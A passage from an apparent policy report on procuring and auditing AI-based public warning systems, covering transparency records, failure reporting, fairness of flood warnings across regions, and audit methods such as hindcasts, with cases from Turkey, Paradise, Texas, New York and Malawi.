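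The town could compare the two versions of its screen in drills, but it would need many cases. With 60 planted errors on each version and a catch rate around 85 per cent, it could measure the difference only to within about 13 percentage points. That would be enough to detect an explanation that badly misleads officers, but it could easily miss a seven-point gain. Until there is better evidence from warning centres, a contract should always require documentation and treat explanations as an optional feature that the supplier has to prove useful.

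### Published records of algorithms

The United Kingdom has a standard format for this documentation, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which public bodies use to publish a record of each algorithmic tool within its scope. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in Government, May 2025) sets out the government's approach. The official *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* covers when to complete and update a record and which information may be exempt.

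Records under the Algorithmic Transparency Standard are hard to find for public warning systems, if any exist. The standard was built for algorithmic tools in government decision-making generally, so a weather service could keep the basic fields but would need to add others for thresholds, misses and false alarms. The template in OECD OPSI's *Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2022) gives each record an identification number, a date of first publication and the dates of later updates. The update dates matter because a supplier may change a model several times a year.

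In England, the Environment Agency already publishes something close to an event record. Its *Historic Flood Warnings* lists the flood alerts and warnings issued since 26 January 2006. A researcher could compare the list with flood records to estimate the false alarm ratio. Misses are harder to find because the list leaves out floods for which nobody issued an alert. Others can calculate a detection rate only if an authority publishes a record of dangerous events as well as its alerts.

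### Trade secrets, security and overload

Suppliers can reasonably keep their source code and trained models from competitors. But nobody could copy Google's software from knowing that it sent 469 of its most urgent alerts for the first earthquake in Turkey in February 2023. Finazzi and colleagues published Earthquake Network's detection method, user numbers and errors while the app was competing with Google's system. A contract can therefore let the supplier mark its code as confidential, but not its detection rate, false alarms or failure reports.

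Companies may also fear that admitting failures will reduce public trust. In Google's survey after the Marmara earthquake, most of the people who said they would trust the alerts less had received theirs after the shaking. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical. But people can tell when an alert was late, so the operator gains little by not admitting it to them.

Security is a better reason for holding back some details. California publishes the magnitudes at which it alerts people, which is harmless because nobody can cause an earthquake to trigger an alert. But publishing how many sensors must agree, within how many seconds and over which data links would help someone fake the signals of an earthquake. In Nevada, five stations were enough to trigger a false alert. The authority should give these details to its auditors and tell the public only that such a rule exists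 and that someone independent has tested it.

Once a threshold is published, people who control the quantity it measures may also be tempted to stay just below it. If the authority warns the public whenever a dam releases more than 200 cubic metres a second, the operator may choose 195 to avoid a warning. An auditor with the logs can look for releases that cluster just below the limit. The authority itself may be tempted to raise the threshold quietly after a run of false alarms, so it should publish every change with its date.

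Too much information can also overwhelm the duty officer. If the screen shows ten items and each takes six seconds to read, the officer spends half of a two-minute veto window reading before checking a gauge. Tiered disclosure solves most of this problem by moving anything that can't change the immediate decision off the screen and into training or the public record.

| Information | Duty officer | Public | Auditors and researchers |
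|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the forecast | On screen | In plain words in the alert | Every forecast, with its time |
| Missing inputs | On screen | In the report on any failure | Full logs |
| Known weaknesses | On screen when they apply | Published | Published, with the tests behind them |
| Alert thresholds | In training | Published, with dates of changes | Published, with the reasons |
| Hits, misses and false alarms | In training | Published | A record of each event |
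| Model version and training data | In training | Summary | Full description |
| Rules for sensor agreement | In training | Withheld | Auditors only, in confidence |
| Source code and trained model | No | Withheld | Auditors only, in confidence |

Tiered disclosure doesn't work if the operator puts its failures in a confidential tier. If the only outsider who knew about the 469 alerts had been an auditor bound by confidentiality, officials in other countries would have learned nothing from them. Event records can be public without exposing anyone's movements. Mousavi and colleagues assessed the Marmara alerts in areas about 20 km across, small enough to show where alerts came late but too large to identify a phone's owner.

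### A sample record and a deadline for reporting failures

The example town publishes the entire record below for its flood model and updates it whenever the model, the threshold or the results change.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and dates | FL-07; first published 2 September 2025; updated 12 November 2026 |
| Who answers for it | Head of civil protection, with phone number and email address |
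| Role | Proposes river flood alerts. Advice to prepare goes out after 30 minutes unless the duty officer stops it; an evacuation order needs approval |
| Model | Version 3.2, trained on river levels and rainfall from 1985 to 2020 |
| Threshold | Proposes an evacuation order at a 30 per cent chance that the river will pass 5.2 metres (40 per cent until 1 March 2026) |
| Performance | At the old threshold, 8 of 10 floods alerted in time and 4 of 12 alerts false. The true detection rate could be anywhere from 49 to 94 per cent |
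| Known weaknesses | No flood above 6.1 metres in the training data; tends to underestimate sudden cloudbursts |
| If data are missing | Without the upstream gauge, the model forecasts from rainfall alone and the screen shows a warning |
| Failures | 14 January 2026: alert reached Mill Street after the water, because a gauge had frozen. Counts published 19 January, cause 20 February |
| Held back | Rules for sensor agreement and source code, which the auditor has examined |

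The performance entry names the old threshold because those results don't describe the system as it now runs.

The contract should also set deadlines for reporting failures, defined as missed events, false alarms that reached the public, and alerts sent at too low a level. If the definition left out that last group, an operator could count the half a million lower-level alerts Google sent in Turkey as successes.

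| Time after the event | What the operator publishes |
|---|---|
| 7 days | What the system estimated and when, how many alerts it sent at each level, and what actually happened |
| 45 days | A preliminary cause, and any temporary change to the system |
| 6 months | The full cause, the repair, and the result of running the event through the repaired system |

Google's Venezuelan count and the USGS explanation suggest that the first two deadlines are realistic. Early figures will sometimes be wrong, so the operator should be able to correct them if the originals stay visible. The seven-day report contains no finding of fault, which gives a supplier's lawyers less reason to delay it. Under this rule, Google would have published the figure of 469 alerts and the estimate of 4.5 to 4.9 by 13 February 2023, more than five months before it defended the system's performance to the BBC.

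Contract terms don't bind a supplier that has no contract with the issuing authority. Google, for example, sends its earthquake alerts directly to phone owners, so no authority pays for them or can withhold payment. Where national law controls who may alert the public, a government can make meeting these deadlines a condition of permission. Elsewhere, it can ask for the same reports and tell residents whether it received them.

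## Defining and measuring fairness in warnings

The town's published record gives one detection rate for the whole town, so nobody can tell whether both missed floods hit the same few streets. To find out, the authority has to decide what ought to be equal across places or groups, and then measure its results separately for each one.

### Five things that could be equal

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it becomes unequal |
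|---|---|---|
| Reach | Share of people in the warning area who receive the alert | A village has no mobile signal |
| Detection rate | Share of floods with a timely alert | One river has gauges and another has none |
| Reliability | Share of alerts that a flood follows | The model exaggerates floods on small rivers |
| Lead time | Notice that at least nine in ten people get | Water reaches the hills in one hour and the town in six |
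| Understanding and action | Share of people with the alert who take the advised action in time | Some residents can't read the language |

Some of these should not be equal. To give the hills as much notice as the town, the authority would have to either warn the hills on an earlier, less certain forecast, which means more false alarms, or delay the town's alert, which helps nobody. Equal notice also doesn't protect everyone equally, because a care home needs longer to evacuate than most households. A better measure is the share of people who got at least as much notice as they needed.

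Suppliers often use terms from machine learning. "Equal opportunity" usually means equal detection rates across groups. "Demographic parity" means that every group gets alerts equally often. This makes little sense for floods, because a street beside the river should get more alerts than one on the hill.

### Two regions with 50 floods each

Suppose the authority has 1,000 days of records for each of two regions, and region B has fewer gauges than region A. The last column gives region B's results if the authority lowers the alert threshold there.

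| | Region A | Region B | Region B, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Hits | 45 | 30 | 45 |
| False alarms | 30 | 20 | 105 |
| Floods missed | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Alerts that came true | 60% | 60% | 30% |

At the original thresholds, 60 per cent of alerts in both regions are followed by a flood, so residents of A and B have equally good reason to believe an alert. But B's residents get no timely warning of 40 per cent of their floods, compared with 10 per cent in A. Both figures are correct, so the supplier can call the system fair based on the first while B's residents call it unfair based on the second. With 50 floods in each region, the gap in detection is too large to attribute to chance (the 95 per cent intervals for the detection rates are 79 to 96 per cent in A and 46 to 72 per cent in B).

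Lowering B's threshold equalizes the miss rates but makes the alerts half as reliable. Only 15 of the 100 extra alerts are followed by a flood. The extra alerts may still be worth sending. If a flood without an alert costs 20 times as much as acting on an alert, as in the earlier examples, the 15 extra hits save 15 × 19 = 285 and the 85 extra false alarms cost 85.

That calculation assumes that people keep responding. Forty-five hits protect more people than 30 only if the share of residents who act falls by less than a third, for instance from 60 per cent to somewhere above 40. If so many false alarms reduce the share by more than a third, B's residents will be worse protected than before, even though the authority can report equal miss rates.

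### Why equal reliability and equal error rates conflict

Let p be the share of days with a flood, D the detection rate and R the share of alerts that come true. Over N days there are D × p × N hits, and for every hit there are (1 − R)/R false alarms. Dividing the false alarms by the number of quiet days, (1 − p) × N, gives the share of quiet days with a false alarm:

F = D × p/(1 − p) × (1 − R)/R.

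If two regions have the same detection rate and the same share of alerts that come true, the share of quiet days with false alarms depends only on how often it floods. Suppose a third region has 100 floods in 1,000 days and, like region A, a detection rate of 90 per cent and alerts that come true 60 per cent of the time. It would have 90 hits and 60 false alarms. Those false alarms would fall on 6.7 per cent of its 900 quiet days, compared with 3.2 per cent in region A. All three measures can be equal only if floods are equally common in both places or there are no false alarms. Computer scientists proved a general version of this in 2016, during a dispute over software that US courts used to predict reoffending.

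Floods are equally common in A and B, so the formula allows the two regions to be equal on all three measures, but the quality of B's forecasts prevents it. Suppose B's model gives a 30 per cent chance of a flood on 100 wet days, and floods follow on 30 of them. The model is calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as it predicts. But the authority can only alert on all 100 days, with 70 false alarms, or on none, with 30 missed floods.

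A new gauge upstream lets the model tell those days apart. The model now forecasts a 65 per cent chance of flooding on 40 of them, 26 of which flood, and about 7 per cent on the other 60, four of which flood. Like the old forecasts, these are calibrated, but alerts on the 40 days catch 26 of the 30 floods with only 14 false alarms. No threshold could have achieved this with the old forecasts, because the model gave all 100 days the same probability. Better data can reduce both misses and false alarms, whereas moving the threshold trades one for the other.

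Calibration alone is therefore a weak fairness requirement. A model that gave B a 5 per cent chance of flooding every day of the year would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to issue a warning.

### Unequal data

Tiggeloven and colleagues quote a figure of 37 weather radars in Africa and 636 in Europe and the United States combined. Africa has about 50% more land, so the gap per square kilometre is even wider, though they describe the two areas as similar in land and population. AI research on warnings also includes comparatively few case studies in Africa and South America.

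Missing observations affect both how AI models are trained and how they are tested. Most global AI weather models learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which has a value for every place and hour. *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) points out that observations constrain those values much less where they are sparse. ERA5's rainfall values come from a physics model rather than rain gauges, so an AI model trained on ERA5 learns some of the physics model's mistakes. Developers also commonly test against ERA5, so an AI model that reproduces ERA5's mistakes in central Africa scores well there.

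### Forecast skill by income and region

Linsenmeier and Shrader (2023), in *Global inequalities in weather forecasts*, found that conventional temperature forecasts made seven days ahead in high-income countries are on average more accurate than those made one day ahead in low-income countries. They attribute this partly to weather in low-income countries being harder to predict and partly to those countries having fewer weather stations and balloons, which report less regularly.

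AI forecasts seem at first to reverse the pattern. *SAFE* (Masi and Balestriero, 2025) compared six AI models' forecasts for 2020 across country income groups, using temperature about 1.5 km up and a measure of air pressure patterns at a higher altitude. At 12 hours ahead, four of the six did worst in low-income countries. From 48 hours on, all six had larger errors in richer countries, which Masi and Balestriero describe as a growing bias against high-income countries.

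A more likely explanation is that the weather varies more in the middle latitudes, where most rich countries are. A forecast that is typically wrong by 2 degrees is useful where the temperature normally varies by 5, but one that is wrong by 0.9 degrees is nearly useless where it varies by 1. An authority that compares regions should therefore measure how much each forecast improves on a simple guess, such as the average for the date. It should also check forecasts against instruments on the ground, since Masi and Balestriero checked theirs against the ERA5 reanalysis.

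It is still unclear whether AI widens the gap in forecast quality between rich and poor places. *Whose weather is it?* (Olivetti and Messori, 2025) proposes that forecast improvements from AI should be equally likely for every group. Mozaffari and colleagues report that Olivetti and Messori found larger gains from ECMWF's AI model in wealthier and more densely populated regions. A second test at ECMWF gave weaker results. In *Does better mean better forecasts for everyone?*, Ben Bouallègue, Janoušek and Olivetti (2025) counted the places where the AI model predicted temperature better than the physics model in summer 2025, then repeated the count for only land, flat, rich or urban areas. The AI model did better in more than half of places overall, and terrain mattered most in the northern hemisphere. Income and urban cover made less difference, and in the north the AI's gains were if anything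 less common in rich areas. However, the test left out the tropics, where most low-income countries are.

A model can serve groups unequally without any information about them, as with race and the gun detector in Baltimore County. ECMWF's model had no information about income, but rich and poor places differ in terrain, location and the number of weather stations.

The evidence on rainfall forecasts in Africa is more encouraging. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) compares two AI models with ECMWF's physics model and reports better forecasts over most of the continent. The gain was 7 to 10 per cent in eastern and southern Africa in their best seasons, but only 3 to 5 per cent in the Congo Basin. Around Cameroon and Gabon, it exceeded 15 per cent one day ahead between June and September, but fell to 2 to 5 per cent at longer range.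 These figures measure improvement over the physics model, so the AI forecasts may still be poor where that model performs poorly.

Satellites can partly make up for missing radars. *An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting* (Google's 2025 paper on its model for forecasting rain a few hours ahead) reports that the model raises forecasts in the Global South to about the level of a standard physics model in the Global North. This compares a new system in the South with an older one in the North, so it is evidence of progress rather than equality. Google's clearest success was at 2.4 mm of rain an hour, far below a cloudburst. For heavier rain, the model increasingly overpredicted at longer lead times.

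Google scored the forecasts by dividing hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. Region A scores 0.56 and region B 0.43, but B's score falls to 0.29 once the authority lowers B's threshold. The score weights false alarms and misses equally, so an authority that used it to choose B's threshold would leave B with 20 missed floods.

Google's river model also forecasts for rivers without gauges, which could help region B considerably. But without a gauge, an authority has little to check the forecasts against. The supplier can test how well the model works on such rivers by leaving a gauged river's data out of the training, running the model on that river's past floods and comparing the forecasts with the gauge readings. The result is informative for region B only if the chosen rivers resemble B's. Satellite images and residents' records of past floods can provide a rougher check on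 B's rivers directly.

### Who receives the alert

In Liberia, ITU's map of people at risk who live without a mobile signal lets officials estimate the reach of mobile alerts before a disaster and see which villages need a siren or a volunteer with a megaphone. The estimate is an upper limit, since people with a signal may have no phone or have it switched off. In villages without a signal, a better flood forecast would not help anyone until the authority had another way to deliver the alert.

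When a fire killed 85 people in and around Paradise, California, on 8 November 2018, the town of 26,000 people had mobile coverage in most places and had practised for wildfires. Graham (2026) explains in *Paradise Revisited* that the county's alert system, CodeRED, contacted only people who had signed up, about a third of residents. Up to 60 per cent of its alerts failed to connect, because phones were off or silenced or the numbers were out of date. If those failures were spread evenly, the system may have reached as few as 13 per cent of residents (a third of 40 per cent).

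The alerts were also late. The fire reached the town at 7:44 a.m., but the county did not begin sending evacuation messages until 7:57. Many residents learned of the fire from neighbours or from police with loudspeakers.

More than three-quarters of the dead were over 65 or had disabilities, while about a quarter of residents were 65 or older. Failed alerts may explain only part of this, since older and disabled people also find it harder to leave. But opt-in alerts particularly disadvantage people who have trouble with online forms or don't know the system exists. The county has since replaced CodeRED with a system that can record users' medical needs and send alerts in more languages, but by January 2026 it had only about a quarter as many registered users as CodeRED had had. Cell broadcast requires no registration, and Paradise has installed 21 sirens that don't depend on phones.

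### Who can act on it

The best worldwide figures on who receives warnings come from the World Risk Poll, for which Gallup interviewed more than 143,000 people in 140 countries and territories in 2025. Lloyd's Register Foundation, which runs the poll, asked people about the disaster that had affected them most in the previous five years. Overall, 80 per cent had received at least one warning. In Central and Western Africa, only 47 per cent had, according to the foundation's *From alert to agency*.

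| | Low-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Received a warning | 64% | 84% (includes upper-middle-income countries) |
| Could act, if warned | 48% | 71% |
| Both | About 31% | About 60% |

The first row comes from Paul's *One in three people unable to act on disaster warnings*, and the last row is the product of the other two. If low-income countries warned as large a share of their people as high-income countries do, the share who were warned and could act would rise from 31 to 40 per cent. If warning coverage stayed the same but the people warned were as able to act as those in high-income countries, it would rise to 45 per cent. Shelters, transport and household plans may therefore reduce inequality slightly more than wider warning coverage would, though low-income countries need both.

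The poll also asked how many warnings people received. Of those who received one warning, 37 per cent could act, compared with 51 per cent of those who received two and 64 per cent of those who received three. Lloyd's Register Foundation uses these figures to argue for sending warnings through several channels. But the type of danger may explain some of the difference, because a hurricane leaves more time than an earthquake both to send several warnings and to act on them.

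Almost 220 million adults got no warning, although 77 per cent of them owned a mobile phone. The poll doesn't show whether the authority failed to detect the danger, decided not to send an alert, or sent one that never arrived. It also includes only survivors, so it probably overstates somewhat how well warnings worked.

AI could help people act on warnings by tailoring instructions to them. Lim (2026) tested this in *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* with Climate RADAR, which uses a language model to turn flood and heatwave alerts into personal advice. The evaluation combined simulations, a city pilot and a study with 52 users. Lim measured the share of participants who carried out the recommended action within 15 minutes, then tried two changes for the groups that did worst.

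| Version | Everyone | Elderly people | Recent migrants | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | 78% | 63% | 66% | 15 points |
| Simpler words and pictograms | 79% | 71% | 73% | 8 points |
| The same, with step-by-step directions to a shelter | 80% | 75% | 77% | 5 points |

The two changes, pictograms and directions, came from interviews in which participants described unfamiliar terms and trouble finding shelters. The changes narrowed the gap by helping the groups that did worst, without lowering the overall result. Neither required a better forecast, and a town could print both without any AI.

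Lim's results are too weak to support a purchase. Lim gives no group sizes. If a quarter of the 52 users were elderly, the rise from 63 to 75 per cent would amount to one or two people. The original 15-point gap is also between elderly users and all users, including the elderly. On the same assumption, the other users would have acted 83 per cent of the time, making the gap between the two groups 20 points. In another of Lim's tables, the gap shrinks to 7 points rather than 5. Lim also set out to measure results for people with disabilities, but neither table reports them separately.

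### Three aims

Closing a gap in errors between areas is a poor aim in itself. Masi and Balestriero give a perfect fairness score to any model whose errors are equal everywhere, however large they are. The authority could likewise equalise A and B by raising A's threshold until A also missed 40 per cent of its floods, without helping anyone in B.

The authority can avoid this by trying to save the most lives in total, giving priority to the worst-protected people, or guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of protection and then saving as many lives as possible.

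All three aims favour a lower threshold for B, as long as people keep responding. B's residents get both the extra warnings and the extra false alarms, so giving B priority does not justify alerts that leave B worse off. At the earlier cost ratio of 20 to 1, the 100 extra alerts are worth sending on average, because 15 per cent of them come true and only 5 per cent need to.

The aims can lead to different thresholds if a flood costs only five times as much as acting on an alert. An alert is then worth sending only when the chance of a flood is above 20 per cent, so an authority that wants the greatest total benefit would keep the old threshold. An authority that gives priority to the worst protected might still lower it, because false alarms cost B's shopkeepers a day's takings while misses endanger people in ground-floor flats. Guaranteeing a detection rate of 75 per cent would require 38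 hits and add at most about 45 false alarms, because lowering the threshold first adds the alerts most likely to be followed by a flood.

The choice is harder when the authority spends money, because a gauge in one region doesn't improve warnings in the other. Suppose the authority can buy six gauges, and each flood threatens 1,000 people in region A or 200 in region B. Over the next 50 floods in each region, each gauge would allow the authority to give timely warnings for an average of 0.5 more floods if placed in A, or 2 more if placed in B. On average, the authority could therefore warn 500 more people in time with a gauge in A, or 400 more with one in B.

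| Aim | Gauges in A | Gauges in B | Detection rate in A | Detection rate in B | Extra people warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most lives saved | 6 | 0 | 96% | 60% | 3,000 |
| Priority for the worst protected | 0 | 6 | 90% | 84% | 2,400 |
| At least 75 per cent everywhere | 2 | 4 | 92% | 76% | 2,600 |

In the first row, every warning is equally likely to save a life. If people in B are more than 1.25 times as likely to die in a flood without a warning, perhaps because their houses are weaker, saving the most lives also means putting all six gauges in B. If people in B are less able to act on a warning, as people in poor countries are in the World Risk Poll, there is less reason to put gauges there and more reason to provide shelters and transport.

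For a public authority, the guaranteed minimum is the most defensible of the three. If the authority only maximised lives saved, B might stay at 60 per cent for as long as A had more people. Always putting the worst protected first could use up the budget on a remote hamlet where each gauge protects a dozen people. The weakness of a minimum is that somebody has to choose it, and an authority may be tempted to pick the level it already achieves. It should therefore set the figure with residents before it calculates the results.

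The minimum should also cover whether alerts reach residents. If B's detection rate reaches 76 per cent but only half its residents receive the alerts, a resident gets a timely warning of about 38 per cent of floods on average. In that case, B should buy sirens next rather than gauges.

### Measuring groups without sensitive data on individuals

An authority can make these comparisons without a register of who is disabled, poor or foreign-born. EU law allows the use of sensitive data to detect bias only where strictly necessary, so the authority should first try methods that don't require such data.

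The simplest method is to compare places. The census office publishes data on age, language and income for small areas, and the authority knows where and when floods occurred and which areas it warned. The authority can group the areas into four income bands and calculate the detection rate and lead time for each. ECMWF used a similar method in its comparison of rich and urban areas. The method fails for groups that are spread evenly across areas. If 2 per cent of residents in every district are deaf, the districts will look equal even if no deaf resident hears the siren.

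For those groups, the authority can run an anonymous survey after each major alert, asking whether people received the alert, had enough time, understood it and acted. Respondents can add an age band, first language or disability, but are not asked for a name or an exact address. Measuring a gap between two groups to within about 10 percentage points either way takes roughly 170 replies from each. If 2 per cent of respondents are deaf, getting 170 replies from deaf people would take 8,500 replies in total, so it is easier to ask associations of deaf people to send the survey to their members. Their members may be better informed than other deaf residents, in which case the survey will underestimate the gap.

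The authority should choose which groups to compare before it sees the results. If it compares 20 groups that are treated equally, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one will appear to differ (1 − 0.95²⁰, if the comparisons are independent and use a 5 per cent significance level). It should also combine or withhold results for very small groups, because a result such as "one wheelchair user on Mill Street did not evacuate" identifies a person without naming them.

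Sometimes the authority can test the equipment without data on people's characteristics. It can check whether the siren is audible inside closed bedrooms, open an alert with a screen reader, and time the walk to the shelter at the pace of someone with a walking frame. Tests in Paradise showed that people could not always hear the new sirens indoors, so the town added plug-in devices with flashing lights for residents who are hard of hearing.

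These methods rely on survey answers, so they leave out the people who died, whom the warning failed most completely. After a fatal flood, the authority should ask the coroner for the number of deaths by age band and by place of death, and compare these totals with the census. In Paradise, where 73 of the 85 victims died in their homes, such a count would point to people who never got the alert or could not leave.

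## Auditing the system before and after it goes live

An authority needs to look for a warning system's weaknesses before residents depend on it, not only after people have died in a flood. An audit compares the system with written requirements, using evidence that someone other than the supplier has checked. Auditing has to continue after launch because suppliers update their models and staff change how they use the system.

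### The audit in order

| Step | Evidence | Who checks it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the purpose and boundary | A statement of what the system may do, and a diagram of everything between the sensors and the public | Head of civil protection and the auditor | No purchase |
| Write requirements into the contract | A measure, a pass mark and a consequence for each requirement | Auditor and lawyer | No signature |
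| Hindcast | Results on past floods kept out of training | Auditor, who runs the test or watches it | Supplier repairs the model; auditor tests it on other floods |
| Run in parallel | Stored outputs from at least one flood season, beside those of the existing system | Forecasters; auditor checks a sample | Longer run, or no launch |
| Hold a full drill | Timed logs from the first sensor reading to test phones, sirens and the bus company | Auditor, as observer | Repair, then repeat the whole drill |
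| Approve with limits | A signed decision naming the places, dangers and arrangement it covers, with an expiry date | Head of civil protection | The old system stays |
| Monitor | Monthly counts of hits, misses, false alarms and outages | The authority's analyst; auditor once a year | The system loses some of its authority, for instance from automatic issue to prior approval |
| Re-test after every model change | The same hindcast and a short parallel run | Auditor | Return to the previous version |
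| Investigate failures and near misses | Preserved logs and interviews | Someone outside the operating team | The affected function stops until repaired |

The pass marks are set before the tests because people who have already seen the results can choose marks to fit them. If a model only advises forecasters, they can start comparing its output with their existing forecasts once the first step is complete.

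### Where the system ends

At 5:10 a.m. on 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River in central Texas peaked at more than 11 metres at the town of Hunt. At least 135 people died in the region's floods, 117 of them in Kerr County. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) explains that the lowest level of flash flood warning is not sent to mobile phones. The local forecast office had decided to label all its flash flood warnings with the higher levels, "considerable" or "catastrophic", so that every one would reach phones.

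An audit that covered only the forecasters' work would count a lowest-level warning as a hit even though it never reached a phone. The audit should therefore extend to the people who receive the alert. The office's solution of giving every warning one of the higher labels also makes the label less informative to residents, and an auditor can't test how well forecasters separate dangerous flash floods from ordinary ones.

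### What a contract should measure

Some projects have no standard to audit against. GAO, for example, found no measurable performance goals for the AI translation programme. New York's gunshot detection contract had a precise goal, but it measured the wrong thing.

ShotSpotter uses microphones around a city and an algorithm that flags sounds resembling gunfire. The company's staff listen to each recording and decide whether to alert the police. The alerts go to officers instead of the public, but an authority buying a flood model has to specify the same things. From 2022, the contract required a score of at least 90 per cent on this formula:

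alerts sent / (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed).

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* found that in 2022 the company met the target everywhere except Manhattan. But in the months the auditors sampled in 2022 and 2023, only 8 to 20 per cent of alerts led to confirmed shootings.

The formula counts every alert as a success, including false ones. In February 2022, Manhattan had 105 alerts, 25 missed shootings and 5 wrongly dismissed ones, for a score of 78 per cent. Another 165 alerts would have raised the score to 90 per cent, even if fireworks had caused them all. The audit gives no evidence that the company sent extra alerts for this reason, but the contract gave it an incentive to do so. If 20 per cent of the 105 alerts were real shootings, the system caught 21 and missed 30, a detection rate of 41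 per cent. This is a rough estimate, because police may find no trace of a real shot.

That uncertainty affects the audit's own figures. Of 940 alerts in June 2023, police confirmed 122 as shootings, found 47 to be something else, and could not determine the cause of the other 771. The false alarm ratio was therefore between 5 and 87 per cent. The police department argued that later evidence may confirm more shootings, but it did not track whether this happened. A contract for a flood warning system should specify who decides whether a flood occurred, on what evidence and by when.

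The baseline a contract sets for comparison matters as much as the measure. Public data suggested that police reached ShotSpotter alerts about five minutes faster than emergency calls, but those calls included robberies and assaults. When the auditors compared the alerts only with calls about outdoor gunfire, the advantage fell to 1 minute 38 seconds. The police replied that the real advantage is larger because callers hesitate before phoning. They have a point, and nobody phoned about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings.

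The auditors recommended that the police not renew the ShotSpotter contract without a more thorough evaluation. The police disagreed, and the Comptroller later refused to register the renewal. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* cites the lack of any penalty for false alerts, along with breaches of procurement rules.

### Keeping past floods out of training

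A hindcast makes the model forecast past floods using only the information available before each one. The test is fair only if the model was not trained on those floods.

The auditor should keep the whole test flood out of the training data, along with several days on either side and records from neighbouring rivers that the same storm flooded. Developers often set aside a random fifth of their data for testing, which does not work for floods. A four-day flood produces 96 hourly records, and a random split puts about 77 of them in the training data and 19 in the test. For most test records, the training data will then include a record of the same river from an hour earlier or later.

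Rainfall data can also inflate the flood model's test results. A test that uses the rain that actually fell shows how the model would perform with a perfect weather forecast. The test should instead use the forecasts available at the time. Rerunning an AI weather model trained on data from 1979 to 2017 to "forecast" the rain before a 2013 flood is not a fair substitute, because its training data includes that week's weather.

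A supplier can also overfit by testing too often. Suppose it tries 20 versions of a model on the same 24 floods, and each version has a true detection rate of 75 per cent. If their errors are independent, there is a 91 per cent chance that the best version catches at least 21 of the floods (88 per cent). Versions of one model usually make similar errors, which reduces the effect, but the auditor should still withhold some floods from the supplier's tests.

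Excluding a flood from the training data means retraining the model, which usually only the supplier can do. Google Research's *The next chapter in flood resilience* announced the release of the model architecture and training pipeline behind Google's flood forecasts, after tests with partners such as the Czech weather and water service. An auditor with enough computing power and data could use such a release to retrain the model without chosen floods. If the model is closed, the auditor can test it only on floods that happened after its training data ends.

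### Getting more evidence from rare events

One river rarely has enough floods for a useful test, so the auditor can add floods from similar rivers. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* applied this approach worldwide. It tested an AI model on rivers treated as having no gauge and found that the model's forecasts of extreme floods up to five days ahead were about as reliable as, or more reliable than, a leading global system's same-day estimates.

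The auditor should choose the similar rivers by size, slope and climate before seeing any results, and report results for each river as well as the total. Floods from the same storm are not independent evidence. If 60 floods come from 20 storms, three from each, with a correlation of 0.5 within a storm, they count as about 30 independent floods under the adjustment used earlier for drill results.

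Simulated floods can test the AI in conditions missing from the records. The auditor might move a real storm from a neighbouring valley onto the town's river, or increase a storm's rainfall by 30 per cent. If the forecast river level falls when the rain increases and nothing else changes, the AI has a fault. But a physics model usually produces the "true" river level in these tests, so a good result shows only that the AI agrees with the physics model. Simulated floods should therefore never count towards the detection rate.

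Near misses are real events and more common than floods. If the danger level is 5.2 metres and the river peaks at 5.0, there is no flood, but the auditor can still compare the forecast peak with the real one. A model that forecasts such peaks half a metre too low will probably miss floods too. But accuracy on near misses doesn't show that a model will forecast floods well, because it can be accurate at 5.0 metres and fail at 7.

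A record with no failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a system has sent 30 alerts without a false alarm. With a true false alarm ratio of 10 per cent, the chance of such a record would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent, so the record doesn't rule out a ratio of nearly 10 per cent. The auditor can estimate this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of trials, which here gives 3/30, or 10 per cent. (The Wilson interval used earlier is slightly more cautious and gives 11 per cent.) Showing that the ratio is below 1 per cent would take about 300 alerts without a false alarm, or 68 years at the example town's rate of 12 alerts in 1,000 days.

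The shortcut overstates the possible miss rate when there are only a few trials. If a supplier's model "has never missed a flood" in five floods, the shortcut gives an upper limit of 60 per cent, while the exact calculation gives 45. Even with the exact figure, the model might miss nearly half of all floods.

### Comparing AI and physics models

WMO is working on common ways to compare AI and physics-based forecasts. WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) describes an October 2025 workshop where more than 200 experts discussed the problem. Developers often train AI models on the same scores that forecasters use to judge them. Training on some of these scores makes forecasts too smooth, and training on others makes them predict too much rain. An auditor should therefore include at least one score that the developer did not train the model on.

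After the workshop, participants in the Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project agreed a plan for testing AI and conventional models on a shared global dataset. The tests cover extreme events, tropical cyclones and whether forecasts are physically consistent, with particular attention to Africa, South Asia, South America and the polar regions. The participants also aim to avoid testing models on data they were trained on. Forecasting centres run their models from both their own estimate of the current weather and a common one, which helps show whether a model does well because of its design or better starting data.

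The results should help a weather service choose a global model, but a town can't use them to check whether its alert threshold is right. The first round also covers only single forecasts, while an alert threshold requires a probability.

WMO is running a closer equivalent for floods, a pilot study of global river forecasts from private companies, universities and public bodies. It is meant to suggest common formats, ways to verify the forecasts, and requirements for including them in WMO's forecasting system.

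### The Malawi pilot

From April to October 2025, Malawi's weather service worked with the Norwegian weather service and ECMWF to adapt Bris, a Norwegian AI model, for the country. MET Norway's *Successful completion of the AI for EW4All Pilot Project in Malawi* reports that the team also held interviews and focus groups where the forecasters could raise concerns about using AI.

The system takes little computing time to run. Mtilatila and Skålin's *AI for EW4All in Malawi* reports that a ten-day forecast takes 2 minutes on part of a data-centre processor and 19 minutes on a desktop Mac. WMO's *CREWS Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Early Warnings for All (EW4ALL) Malawi Project* (2026) puts the investment at 245,000 Swiss francs.

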